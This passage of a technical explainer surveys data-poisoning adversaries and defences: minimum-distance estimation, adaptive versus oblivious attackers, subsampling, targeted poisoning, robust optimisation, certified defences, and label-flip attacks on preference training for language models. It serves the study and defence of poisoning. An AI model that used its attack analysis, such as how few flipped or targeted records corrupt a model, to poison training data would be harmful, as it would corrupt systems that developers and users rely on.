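Minimum-distance estimation then searches a family of plausible clean distributions and picks the one with the smallest partial distance to the poisoned data. Restricting the search to this family is essential because the partial distance between two distributions is zero whenever they differ in at most a share η of their mass. Without the restriction, the learner could return the poisoned data, including the 1,000.

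### How close this comes to the best possible

With unlimited data, the guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. The truth belongs to the family and lies within total variation distance η of the poisoned distribution. The learner's choice also lies within η of it, so the two are at most 2η apart. The error is therefore at most the largest gap between two members of the family within 2η of each other. By the two-distribution argument, every learner has a worst-case error of at least half that gap, so minimum-distance estimation is within a factor of two of the best possible. In the normal example, its error in the mean is at most 0.251, and the unavoidable error is 0.126.

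Nietert and colleagues turn this into rates using a property called resilience. A distribution is resilient if deleting a small share of its mass and rescaling the rest moves it only a short distance. If deleting any 2η share moves it by at most ρ, the error is at most 2ρ.

For data with d columns and a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the unavoidable error with p = 1 is of the order of σ√(dη). The factor of √d arises from recovering the whole distribution, and an estimate of the mean alone can avoid it. With p = 2, the error is of the order of σ√d however small η is. An adversary who controls 0.01% of the mass can place it at a distance of 100, which adds 0.0001 × 100² = 1 to the average squared distance, and one who controls less can place it further away. If the clean data might contain such rare extremes, the learner can't dismiss them as poison. Data with thinner tails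 don't have this problem.

A real file also has sampling error. Total variation cannot measure it, because the distance between a continuous distribution and any finite sample from it is always 1, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance between them shrinks as the sample grows. Nietert and colleagues show that their estimator's error is at most of the order of ρ plus this distance, and *Wasserstein Filtering* proves a bound of the same form for a method that selects samples, under its own model of contamination. In high dimensions, the distance typically falls as n^(−1/d). With 10 columns, halving it takes 1,024 times as much data, so for many data sets sampling error will be a larger obstacle than the adversary.

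### Tests on image generators

Nietert and colleagues tested the idea on generative adversarial networks. These train an image generator alongside a second network, the critic, whose scores are used to estimate the Wasserstein distance between generated and real images. Partial transport adds a penalty on extreme scores, which takes one line of code and makes the critic less sensitive to outliers.

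In one test, 80% of the training images were handwritten digits and 20% were random noise. In another, 80% were photographs of faces and 20% were digits. In both, the modified generator produced far fewer outliers than the standard one. A third test used small colour photographs with 5% noise and measured Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are closer to clean ones. The modified network scored 18.9, the same network without the change scored 31.4, and two earlier robust methods scored 30.4 and 40.8. The method that scored 40.8 had a different architecture, which probably explains part of its poor result.

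The outliers in these tests were noise or obviously different images, which are much easier to handle than poison chosen to resemble clean data. The researchers also gave the method a rough estimate of the contamination, setting η to 25% when the true share was 20% and to 7% when it was 5%.

Nietert and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't explain the good results either. The guarantee requires a family of distributions that excludes implausible ones, but a large neural network may be able to reproduce the contaminated data as easily as the clean data. Reproducing either would then minimise the training objective, so something in the training process that the theory doesn't cover must have favoured the clean data.

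## Allowing for what the adversary knows

The harm an adversary can do depends on its knowledge as well as its costs and budget. A supplier who corrupts a data source in advance doesn't know which records will end up in the file. An intruder who has read the file knows its records, and may also know which prediction the learner will have to make. For many tasks, knowing which prediction the learner will make helps the adversary far more than seeing the file.

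### Seeing the sample first

An oblivious adversary replaces the population with another distribution within its budget before anyone draws the sample, and the learner receives independent records from that distribution. An adaptive adversary sees the clean sample first, so its change to one record can depend on all the others, a dependence that a transport plan between two populations can't represent.

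Blanc and colleagues give a simple example in which the adversary's knowledge makes a large difference. A learner counts the heads in a file of coin tosses and answers "yes" if the count is a multiple of 100. With a million tosses of a fair coin, the count has a standard deviation of 500, so the answer is "yes" about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary with a small budget can change the coin's bias, but the count still varies by hundreds, so the chance of a "yes" stays close to 1%. An adaptive adversary sees the count and flips at most 50 tosses, or 0.005% of the file, to reach the nearest multiple of 100, so the learner always answers "yes".

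Blanc and colleagues trace the difference between oblivious and adaptive adversaries to the order of the conditions in a guarantee. Against an oblivious adversary, for every distribution within the budget, the learner has to do well on most samples. Against an adaptive one, for most clean samples, it has to do well on every altered file within the budget.

The earlier calculations of the largest shift in a known file already allow for an adaptive adversary, because they start from the file's actual records. Whether the adversary is adaptive matters for guarantees about data not yet collected.

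### Running the learner on a random subsample

Blanc and colleagues conjectured that a learner could neutralise this advantage by discarding most of its data at random, and Blanc and Valiant proved it. Take any learner that uses n records. Collect a larger file of m records, let the adaptive adversary alter it, and run the learner on n records picked at random from the result. If

m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴),

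this is equivalent, up to ε, to running the learner on n records from an oblivious adversary with the same cost function. The O hides an unspecified constant, and d is the number of values a record can have after the adversary has dealt with it, including its original value.

Two adversaries are "equivalent up to ε" if, for any yes-or-no test of the output, the highest probabilities of a "yes" that they can achieve differ by at most ε. One such test is whether the estimate misses the truth by more than 0.1. If an oblivious adversary can cause such a miss at most 5% of the time and ε is 1%, an adaptive one can cause it at most 6% of the time.

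For an adversary who deletes records, d is 2, because each record is either kept or deleted. It is also 2 for an adversary who flips yes-or-no labels. If the adversary can rewrite a record into anything, d is the number of possible records, but the formula uses only its logarithm. For a 64-bit record, ln d is about 44.

In the coin example, suppose the learner picks 10,000 of the million tosses at random. The adversary can still make the total number of heads a multiple of 100. But the number of heads in the subsample varies with which tosses the learner picks, with a standard deviation of about 50, so it is a multiple of 100 only about 1% of the time.

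Subsampling only stops the adversary from exploiting the exact contents of the file. On average, the subsample still contains the same share of altered records as the file. The learner must also keep its choice of records secret until the adversary has finished, because an adversary who can rewrite 1% of a million records and knows which 10,000 the learner will use can rewrite all 10,000.

Blanc and colleagues show that a learner doesn't need this protection if it uses the data only through approximate averages of chosen functions, because it is already safe from the extra power of adaptive adversaries. They also prove that if any modified learner using m records can match the original's performance against an oblivious adversary, then subsampling from a file of the order of m² records can too. A better method could need fewer records, but it couldn't succeed where subsampling fails at every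 file size.

### Why subsampling works

Part of the proof shows that an adaptive adversary can do anything an oblivious one can. The adaptive adversary applies the oblivious adversary's plan to the sample record by record. The plan's average cost is within the budget, but its cost on a particular sample may exceed it. Blanc and Valiant show that restoring an average of at most 5√m records to their original values brings the cost back within the budget. If m is large enough, a random subsample of n records rarely includes any of the restored ones.

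It is harder to show that an adaptive adversary can do little more than an oblivious one. The proof can't simply match each adaptive adversary with one oblivious adversary that imitates it, as Blanc and Valiant show with a fair coin and an adversary who may change half of the tosses. After seeing the tosses, the adversary flips whichever side is less common, which makes them all heads or all tails. A subsample of two tosses is then two heads half the time and two tails the other half. Independent tosses of a single coin can't produce this, whatever its bias.

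But an oblivious adversary can produce it by tossing its own coin in advance and setting every toss in the sample to that result. A random choice among oblivious adversaries can't do better on average than the best of them, so the adaptive adversary has gained nothing.

Blanc and Valiant prove that, after subsampling, every adaptive adversary is close to a random choice of this kind. To find the choice, they imagine revealing k randomly selected records of the altered file and treat each possible outcome as a separate case. In the coin example, revealing one toss is enough, because all the others match it. In general, k must be large enough that the records in the subsample are nearly independent once the k records are known. They prove this near-independence using a strengthened version of the pinning lemma, which statistical physicists and computer scientists discovered independently. The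 strengthened version requires k to be of order n² ln d/ε².

The k records also have to be a small part of the file. Revealing too much of the file would leave cases that no oblivious adversary could produce within its budget. For example, if the whole file were known, the only possible values would be the ones in it, even if the population had billions. Setting m on the order of k² meets both requirements and gives the formula in the theorem.

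### Tasks where seeing the sample helps

The learner does need more data for some tasks. Blanc and Valiant prove this using the task of estimating how many different values a population contains when all are equally common. Suppose the answer is either 10,000 or 1,000,000, and the adversary may delete half of the data. Among 300 records from a population with 10,000 values, the chance of at least one repeated value is about 99%. With 1,000,000 values, an oblivious adversary can't raise that chance above 9%. The learner can therefore tell the two cases apart by looking for a repeat.

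An adaptive adversary sees 600 records and must leave 300 of them. With 10,000 possible values, only about 35 of the 600 records typically share a value with another, so the adversary can delete all of those and leave no repeats. If the learner doesn't know in advance which values are in use, 300 different values give it no useful evidence. In general, an adaptive adversary raises the number of records the learner needs from about the square root of the number of possible values to about that number itself.

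Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a gap in a more common task. The data have k independent columns, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The learner has to decide whether all the true means are zero or whether, taken together as a point, they lie at least a distance α from zero. If an adversary controls a share η of the records, the number the learner needs, up to logarithmic factors, is

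max{√k/α², kη³/α⁴, min(k^(2/3) η^(2/3)/α^(8/3), kη/α²)} against an oblivious adversary, and
max{√k/α², kη²/α⁴} against an adaptive one.

With a million columns, α = 0.1 and η = 1%, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs about 100,000 records without an adversary, about 215,000 against an oblivious adversary and about 1,000,000 against an adaptive one.

Canonne and colleagues point out that keeping training data secret could therefore be a partial defence, but their method for exploiting the secrecy takes too long to run on large problems. They give evidence that any fast method needs as many records against an oblivious adversary as against an adaptive one. Estimating the means takes on the order of k/α² records against either adversary.

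These increases are all compatible with Blanc and Valiant's theorem, which allows for a larger file. With infinitely many possible values, however, ln d can be infinite, and the theorem may give no finite file size. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) found a learning task of this kind that can be solved with a finite sample when an oblivious adversary adds records, but not when an adaptive one does, even if that adversary knows nothing about the population beyond the sample. Real data have finite precision, so their result doesn't rule out subsampling in practice, but it shows that the dependence on d can't be removed entirely.

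### A file of fixed size

The theorem is of little help to an auditor, who usually has to judge a file of fixed size. For a learner that uses 100 records, with d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a file size of 480 billion records times the unknown constant. If the constant is 1, a file of a million records is large enough for a subsample of only three.

The formula covers every possible learner, but particular learners can need far fewer records. In the earlier results for a mean under a distance budget of 0.05, a learner with 100 records has a typical error of 0.112 when the adversary can't coordinate its changes. If the adversary can coordinate them, the learner needs about 260 records to reach the same error.

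Subsampling also makes estimates less precise. Using 10,000 records out of a million makes the standard error of a mean ten times larger, with no benefit, since a mean doesn't need the protection. Nor does subsampling help if an oblivious adversary can already ruin the estimate. To get a guarantee for an estimate that uses the whole file, the auditor needs a proof that deals with adaptive adversaries directly.

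### Knowing which prediction to spoil

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who alters a bank's training data to get one loan approved. The applicant is an example of the targeted adversary mentioned earlier, who sees the training sample and the test record before altering a share η of the sample. The learner's error is averaged over all test records, but the adversary may poison the sample differently for each one, which in transport terms means using a separate transport plan for each target.

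*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* analyses this adversary with a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. The learner sees n tosses and has to predict one more. If it knew p, it would always predict the more likely side and be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Its excess error is its actual probability of being wrong minus this minimum. The adversary sees the extra toss and then changes the bias of the training tosses by up to η.

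Suppose η is 0.01, the file is large, and the learner predicts whichever side is more common. An adversary who doesn't know the extra toss can mislead this learner only when p is within about 0.01 of 1/2, and the mistake adds at most 2 percentage points of error. If the adversary knows the toss and p = 1/2, it can lower the share of heads in the file to 0.49 when the toss is heads and raise it to 0.51 when the toss is tails. The learner is then almost always wrong, for an excess error of 50 points.

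A learner can do better by responding less sharply to the data. Let F(p) be the probability that it predicts heads after seeing tosses with bias p. Against this adversary its error is

p · [1 − F(p − η)] + (1 − p) · F(p + η).

At p = 1/2, the excess error is half the increase in F between 1/2 − η and 1/2 + η. At any other bias, the excess is at least half the increase in F over an interval of the same width around that bias. Keeping the excess small therefore requires F to be nearly flat, but the learner also has to predict heads most of the time when heads are clearly more common.

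For η = 0.01, this means that no learner can keep its excess error to 3.5 points at every bias. Suppose one could. At a bias of 0.57, each prediction of tails adds 14 points to the chance of being wrong, so the learner can predict tails at most a quarter of the time. Similarly, it can predict heads at most a quarter of the time at a bias of 0.43. F must therefore rise by at least 0.5 between 0.43 and 0.57. If we split this range into seven intervals of width 0.02, F must rise by at least 0.5/7 = 0.071 over one of them. At the centre of that interval, the adversary can force an excess error of at least half this rise, or 3.6 points, which contradicts the assumption.

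For other small budgets, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.35√η. The published lemma gives a smaller bound of √η/16, or 0.6 points here, because it covers every budget. Its proof is meant to give √η/4, or 2.5 points, when the budget is at most 1/16. Based on the 0.35√η figure, a learner that must keep its excess error below one point can tolerate a budget of at most about 0.08%.

This adversary never looks at the training tosses, but knowing the target is enough to raise the unavoidable excess from the order of η to the order of √η. More data doesn't remove this excess, because for every learner there is a fixed bias at which the adversary can force an excess of order √η at infinitely many sample sizes. Limiting the adversary to exactly 1% of the tosses in the file, instead of to a change of 0.01 in the bias, makes little difference when the file is large.

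### Several coins

Now suppose there are d coins, each with its own bias, and each record names a coin and gives the result of one toss. Here d is the number of coins, not the number of possible values of a record. The adversary learns which coin the learner will have to predict and uses its whole budget on that coin's records. With four coins, each has about a quarter of the records, so 1% of the file is 4% of the target coin's records. The minimum excess error doubles to about 7 points. In general, it is of order √(dη).

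The learner might overcome this if the coins' biases followed a pattern, because the untouched coins would then reveal the target's true bias. The researchers prevent this in their proof by drawing each bias independently at random.

The result extends to other yes-or-no predictions through the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible combination. Those inputs behave like separate coins. For linear classifiers with ten features, d is 11. The best achievable excess error is again of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

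### Noisy labels and deterministic learners

Targeted poisoning does much less harm when some model in the family makes no errors on clean data. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the unavoidable error is then of the order of dη. With noisy labels, it is of the order of √(dη). If dη is 0.0001, noisy labels raise the error about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, ignoring constants.

The lower bound for the noiseless case uses d − 1 rare inputs, each with probability η/2. Each rare input appears in about ηn/2 records, so the adversary can usually relabel all the records for the target input, and the learner can only guess its label. Together, the rare inputs account for (d − 1)η/2 of all predictions. An adversary who didn't know the target could relabel the records for only about two rare inputs.

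A deterministic learner, which always gives the same answer for the same file, can achieve this rate using the split-and-vote method described earlier. Hanneke and colleagues guarantee an error of at most 42dη, while their lower bound is about dη/32, so the constant multiplying dη remains very uncertain.

With noisy labels, deterministic learners other than the majority rule can also fail completely. In the coin problem, if a deterministic learner predicts heads after seeing only tails, a coin that always lands tails defeats it without any poisoning, and the same applies with the sides reversed. Otherwise, its probability of predicting heads rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the coin's bias does, so at some bias the files that lead to each answer have a total probability of 1/2. A theorem by Michel Talagrand implies that almost every file is then within about √(n ln 2n) changes of a file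 that leads to the other answer. With that many changes, the adversary can almost always obtain whichever answer is wrong.

This takes at most about 3,800 changes for a million tosses, or 0.4% of the file, and about 44,000 for 100 million, or 0.04%. The learner is wrong almost every time, although always predicting the same side would be right at least half the time.

Deterministic learners keep some protection when the labels are nearly noise-free. Hanneke and colleagues describe one whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best model's error, plus a term of order dη. They also show that no deterministic learner can bring that multiple below 2.

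### How randomness helps

A randomised learner can avoid this failure in the coin problem by taking a majority vote over a small random subsample of about 1/η tosses. For η = 0.01, it can use 101 tosses, since an odd number prevents ties. If half the tosses in a large file are heads, the adversary can change that share to 49% or 51%, but this moves the chance of a majority of heads in the subsample from 50% to only 42% or 58%. The learner is then wrong 58% of the time instead of almost always.

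The excess error is largest, at about 9 points, when the bias is slightly away from 1/2. Using only 21 tosses lowers this maximum to 6.7 points, because F rises more gradually. For a budget of 1%, the smallest excess error a learner can guarantee in a large file is therefore between 3.5 and 6.7 points.

Subsampling isn't enough for every family of models, because a few changes to a small sample can change many learners' output. For a finite family, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* therefore uses a learner that picks a model at random with probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is the model's error rate on the altered file and t sets how strongly the learner favours accurate models. Altering a share η of the records changes each L by at most η, so it multiplies or divides the probability of picking any model by at most e^(2tη). With two models and η = 0.01, the recommended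 t is 8.3 and this factor is 1.18.

For an infinite family, the learner first draws up a shortlist of models from a random subsample small enough that it rarely contains an altered record. This guarantees an excess error of at most 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), a bound that is useful mainly for showing how the error scales with dη. For one coin and a budget of 1%, the bound is far above 100%, and it falls below 100% only when dη is less than about four in a million.

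An adversary might also be able to read the learner's random numbers before altering the file. The majority vote over 101 tosses would then fail, because the adversary would know which tosses to alter and need to change at most 51 of them. The learner can prevent this by using the whole file to calculate the share q of all possible subsamples in which heads have the majority. It then takes a single random number r between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if r is at most q.

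With equal numbers of heads and tails, the adversary can move q anywhere between 0.42 and 0.58. If r is below 0.42, the learner predicts heads whatever the adversary does, and if r is above 0.58, it predicts tails. The adversary can choose the prediction only when r falls in between, which happens 16% of the time. In the other 84% of cases the learner is wrong half the time, so its total error is 16% + 42% = 58%, the same as when the random numbers were secret. The same conversion works for any randomised learner that makes yes-or-no predictions.

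Once r is known, this learner is deterministic, and the adversary can make it fail almost every time on some coin. But that coin is different for each r, and the learner draws r only after the coin's bias is fixed. If the adversary could choose the coin after seeing r, it would pick one for which q is close to r, and the protection would disappear.

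## Choosing a defence and reading its guarantee

An auditor with the clean file can calculate how far an adversary could move it. A defender about to train a model has only the observed file, which may already contain poison, and has to infer what the clean data could have been. This is easy for a distance budget because distance is the same in both directions. If the adversary moved the data by an average of at most ε, the clean data lie in a ball of radius ε around the observed data. The defender can't tell which distribution in the ball is the clean one, but a model that does well on all of them also does well on the clean one. Distributionally robust optimisation trains the model for the worst distribution in the ball.

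### From a distance to a bound on the loss

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of a model's loss, meaning the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit of distance. Take a transport plan that turns the observed data back into the clean data. Moving a record by a distance d adds at most L · d to its loss, and the average distance is at most ε, so

clean loss ≤ observed loss + ε · L.

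If the observed loss is 0.30, L is 2 and ε is 0.05, the clean loss is at most 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. The bound holds for every model at once, including one the learner fitted to the poisoned file.

The constant L depends on the model, so the learner can reduce it. Suppose a second model has an observed loss of 0.33 but a constant of only 1. Its clean loss is at most 0.38, so it has the better guarantee even though it fits the observed file less well. If ε were below 0.03, the first model would have the better guarantee. A learner can make this comparison across all models by minimising

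observed loss + ε · L(θ).

The second term is a regularisation penalty, which training adds to the loss. For a linear model with coefficients w and absolute error as its loss, moving the inputs by a distance d changes the prediction by at most d times the length of w. If the adversary can alter only inputs, L is therefore the length of w, and the penalty discourages large coefficients. If it can also alter labels, L is the length of w extended by one more coefficient, −1, for the label.

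Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, list several losses for which this bound is exact, including absolute error and the usual losses for logistic regression and support vector machines. For these losses, adding the penalty is the same as training against the worst distribution in the ball. The penalty's form depends on how the budget measures distance. With straight-line distance, the penalty is the ordinary length of w. If distance is the largest change in any one column, the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, because changing every column by some amount then uses no more of the budget than changing one column by that amount.

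Squared error has no finite Lipschitz constant when records can lie anywhere, so the Lipschitz bound does not apply. If the budget ε instead limits the Wasserstein distance with p = 2, the worst root-mean-square error is the observed one plus ε times the length of w.

The penalised model also can't be much worse than the best model for the clean data. If the best model's constant is L, its observed loss is at most its clean loss plus ε · L, and the penalty adds another ε · L. The learner picks the model with the lowest total, so that model's excess error is at most 2 · ε · L, which is 0.20 with the figures above.

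### Drawing the ball in the right direction

Reasoning backwards from the observed data to the true data takes more care when the transport cost of changing x into y differs from that of changing y into x. Suppose tenants can make their electricity meters read low but not high. The cost of lowering a reading is the distance it moves, and the cost of raising it is infinite. The observed readings are 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9, with a mean of 5, and the budget is an average distance of 1. Every true reading was at or above the observed one, so the true mean is between 5 and 6.

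The defender has to calculate the cost of changing each candidate original x into the observed value y. A defender who instead applied the tenants' costs starting from the observed file would consider only lower readings, with means between 4 and 5. That ball contains no possible clean file except the observed file itself. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* calls the set of possible clean distributions the rectification set, to distinguish it from the set of contaminated distributions an adversary could produce. If the adversary adds records, for example, the rectification set contains files with records removed.

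### Whether to assume the worst

The same paper questions whether a defender should train for the worst distribution in the rectification set. A poisoner acts before the learner does, so the learner can instead try to undo the changes by choosing the model and the possible clean distribution that best fit each other. Kuhn and colleagues note that this optimistic approach recovers many standard estimators from robust statistics.

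The two approaches can give very different estimates. Suppose the observed file is 2, 4, 4, 6 and 1,000, the adversary may have rewritten one record, values can range from 0 to 1,000, and the loss is squared error. The ordinary mean is 203. The worst-case learner estimates 402, because the rewritten record might originally have been a second 1,000. The optimistic learner drops the 1,000 and estimates 4. If the clean file was 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9, with a mean of 5, the worst-case estimate is much further off than the undefended mean. But if the 1,000 is genuine, the optimistic learner is badly wrong.

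Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, attribute this conflict to making no assumptions about the clean data. If the clean data could have any distribution, a learner cannot tell a planted outlier from a genuine one, and worst-case training under a count budget gives extra weight to the records with the largest losses. They therefore keep only the distributions in the ball that belong to a plausible family, as minimum-distance estimation does. For a family of single-peaked distributions with thin tails and an unknown centre, they prove that the resulting range for the centre is never wider than a confidence interval based on Huber's estimator.

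### Defences for a fixed file

*Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* was the early statement of the penalty as a defence against poisoning. For a share η of malicious records, it sets the radius of the ball to

sampling error + η · (distance from the clean distribution to the malicious one).

If the radius is at least this large, then with high probability the clean loss is at most the penalised training loss. If 5% of records are malicious and the two distributions are 4 units apart, the poison contributes 0.2 to the radius. A defender rarely knows that distance, which is the main obstacle to using the result.

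The experiments fitted linear regressions to 1,599 red wines and 506 Boston neighbourhoods, and a logistic regression to 48,842 census records, using half of each data set for testing. Penalised models did better than ordinary ones under heavy poisoning but worse on the clean wine data. The corruption was random noise and wrong labels, which is much milder than a worst case, and the experiments tried several penalty strengths instead of calculating one from the radius. The results therefore support regularisation as a defence but do not test the guarantee.

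Li and colleagues treat poisoning and later changes separately. Their adaptive adversary may rewrite a share η of the training sample. After training, the data the model encounters may also differ from the clean population by a limited average distance. Li and colleagues argue against using a single ball for both, because when the distance part shrinks to zero, training concentrates on the records with the largest losses, as in the answer of 402. Their algorithm uses the norm penalty only for the later change. It counters the poison by replacing the weighted averages of inputs that guide training with robust estimates of those averages.

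The guarantee requires a convex loss whose slope with respect to the model's score is at most ζ, which excludes squared error. The clean inputs must have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and the sample must be large enough, roughly in proportion to the number of columns divided by η. There are no assumptions about the labels. The model's worst-case loss is then within a constant times

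σ · ζ · (length of the best w) · √η

of the lowest possible. Cutting the poisoned share from 4% to 1% halves this term. The constant is unspecified, so the result can't certify a particular model.

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) study an adversary who adds records and a defender who removes outliers before fitting a classifier. For a particular data set, they calculate an approximate upper bound on the loss and an attack that often nearly reaches it. A developer with clean data can compare the two to see how much the bound might overstate the danger. The bound assumes that training and test losses are close and that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data.

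"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" tested an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class. On handwritten 1s and 7s with 30% poison added, none of the paper's attacks raised the error above 4%, and the upper bound was 7%. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the ideal filter. A good result on one data set is therefore weak evidence about another, and a filter that estimates class centres from the data needs protection against poisoned samples.

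### Certifying a learner that keeps updating

Many systems learn continually from users, so an adversary can watch the model change and adjust its next submission. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, give a certificate for this setting. They assume that each arriving record is poisoned with a fixed probability η and that every poisoned record lies in a bounded set. The adversary may see the model's whole history and tries to maximise the model's long-run average loss.

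Choose any function λ of the model's parameters. The long-run average loss can't exceed the largest value, over all parameters θ and all permitted poison, of

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ),

where ℓ(θ) is the loss and θ′ stands for the parameters after the next update. Over many updates the changes in λ cancel, because the value after one update is the value before the next, and only the average loss remains. Like the price of a unit of budget in the linear programme, any λ gives a valid bound, and a well-chosen one gives a tight bound.

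For example, suppose the learner keeps a running mean by moving its estimate θ a fraction a of the way towards each new record, the true mean is 0, and no poisoned value z can exceed r. The adversary wants a high estimate, so let the loss be θ, and choose λ(θ) = θ/a. On average, an update changes θ by a · (ηz − θ), so the expression becomes θ + ηz − θ = ηz, which is at most ηr. With η = 0.05 and r = 10, the long-run average estimate can't exceed 0.5. An adversary can reach this bound by always submitting 10, so adapting to the model gives no advantage here.

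Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for linear classifiers that separate two kinds of image, with 1% to 5% of the records poisoned. On three image collections, the loss from every attack they tried stayed below the certificate. They also tested linear reward models trained on scores for the helpfulness and correctness of a language model's answers. Poorly chosen learning rates and penalties gave worse certificates and left the models more vulnerable to actual attacks.

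To calculate a certificate, a developer needs to know the clean distribution or have a trusted sample. The certificate limits the long-run average loss, so the loss at a particular moment can be higher. A developer who releases one snapshot of the model needs a separate guarantee for it.

### Training on preferences when some labels may be flipped

Yang, Xu and Lai, who calculated how many flips an attack on direct preference optimisation needs, also study defences in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). They again assume fixed features, and they also assume that the adversary flips at most K of N comparisons and that training stays within a bounded region. Each comparison has a score, the amount by which flipping its label would change the gradient of the training loss. The score is the same whether or not someone has flipped the label, so the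 defender can calculate it from the poisoned file. A defence called trimming removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, and a softer version gives them less weight.

If δ is the highest score that remains, trimming keeps the average gradient within

(K · δ + sum of the K highest scores) / N + K · δ / (N − K)

of its value on the full clean data. The first part limits the harm from discarding good comparisons, and the second limits the effect of flips that survive. Dividing the total by the curvature of the loss limits the change in the model's parameters.

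This formula can't show that trimming helps. Without a defence, K flips change the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, and this limit is never larger than the one the formula gives with trimming. For example, suppose K is 50 and, of 1,000 comparisons, 50 have a score of 2 and the others have scores of at most 0.5. The limit is 0.10 without the defence and 0.15 with it. A tighter version of the guarantee can give a lower limit, but calculating it requires the clean labels.

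The case for trimming therefore rests on experiments. Yang and colleagues trained models on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model trained on clean data, so lower is better. In the attacked cases, the defender knew the true number of flips.

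| Defence | No attack | Random flips | Highest-scoring flips | Flips aimed at a target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Regularisation | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming and regularisation | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Wasserstein robust training | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

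No defence was best in every column. The correction for random errors did best against random flips and worst against the targeted attack. Trimming alone made the targeted attack more damaging because it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons. Wasserstein robust training had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack, but nearly all of that divergence was present without any attack. The method made the result less accurate, but the adversary could hardly change it.

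### How guarantees are misread

A guarantee that limits the loss can still allow a large shift in the estimate. In the earlier file where 51% of the records are 0 and 49% are 10, the median is 0 and its average absolute error is 4.9. An estimate of 10 has an average absolute error of 5.1, so a guarantee that the loss is at most 5.1 allows any answer from 0 to 10. A bound on the loss gives a useful bound on the estimate only if the loss rises steeply enough away from its minimum. For a mean under squared error, the excess loss equals the squared shift, so an excess of at most 0.04 limits the shift to 0.2.

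A guarantee for a distance budget covers a count budget only if the data have a limited range. If no two permitted records are more than D apart, rewriting a share η of them moves the data by an average distance of at most η · D, so the ball must have a radius of η · D to cover every such attack. For one column with values from 0 to 10 and η = 5%, the radius is 0.5. With p = 2, the radius is √η · D, or 2.24 in the same example.

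Data with a hundred columns, each ranging from 0 to 1, has a diameter of 10 in straight-line distance. If the observed loss is 0.30 and the constant is 2, the bound on the loss after an adversary rewrites 5% of the records is 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.30. For logistic regression, that is worse than the loss of 0.69 from giving both answers equal probability. Chan and colleagues point out that if the loss has no upper limit, the worst case is infinite for any count budget above zero.

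The radius also has to cover sampling error if the claim is about the population rather than the clean file. By the triangle inequality, the two distances add. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) uses a standard result for the sampling part. For n records with d columns, a ball around the clean file contains the population with probability at least 1 − β if its radius is

(ln(c₁/β) / (c₂ · n))^(1/max(d, 2)),

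provided this is no more than 1. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the population, and a defender seldom knows them. Developers who want only to prevent overfitting often use a smaller radius that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, which Li and colleagues say can be enough for that purpose. But if an adversary controls a fixed share of the data, its part of the radius doesn't shrink, so a radius chosen by this rule eventually becomes too small to cover the poison.

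If the budget is set too low, the guarantee may not hold. If the true distance in the first example is 0.10 instead of 0.05, the clean loss can reach 0.50, above the guaranteed 0.40. A defender can test a count budget by comparing randomly chosen records with trusted originals. If 300 records all match, the altered share is below 1% with 95% confidence, as long as the adversary couldn't predict which records the defender would check.

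Setting the budget too high reduces accuracy. When Yang and colleagues trimmed 30% of a file with no flipped labels, the divergence rose from 0 to 0.018. In smaller tests with 5% of the labels flipped, trimming with regularisation left the model further from the clean one than using no defence did, on all three data sets.

A budget chosen for its performance can be too low. In another test, Yang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and selected the assumed budget that brought the model closest to the clean one on held-out data. Of the 36 selected budgets, 21 were below 20%, so those settings had no valid guarantee.

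### Matching the defence to the budget

The table is for a defender who has already estimated the budget from who can alter the data. The defender may also need subsampling if the adversary has seen the whole file, and may need minimum-distance estimation if the learner must recover the whole distribution. The third row reflects the trade-off Bayraktar and Lai found between protecting against small changes and protecting against outliers.

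| What the adversary can do | Suitable estimator or defence | Check that would show it failing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a small share of one column | Median | Too few values lie near the median, so the budget can move it a long way |
| Move one column by a small average distance | Mean | Trusted originals differ from the file by more than the budget, on average |
| Do both to one column | Estimator that caps each record's influence, such as Huber's | The largest shift under either budget is unacceptable |
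| Move a model's training records by a small average distance | Regularisation with a penalty of ε · L | The loss on a trusted sample is clearly above the bound |
| Add or rewrite a share of a model's training records | Robust averaging, or an outlier filter fitted to trusted data | An attack on a clean copy of the file causes unacceptable error |
| Poison a share of a continuing stream | Regularised learner with a certificate for adaptive attacks | A simulated attack has a long-run loss above the certificate |
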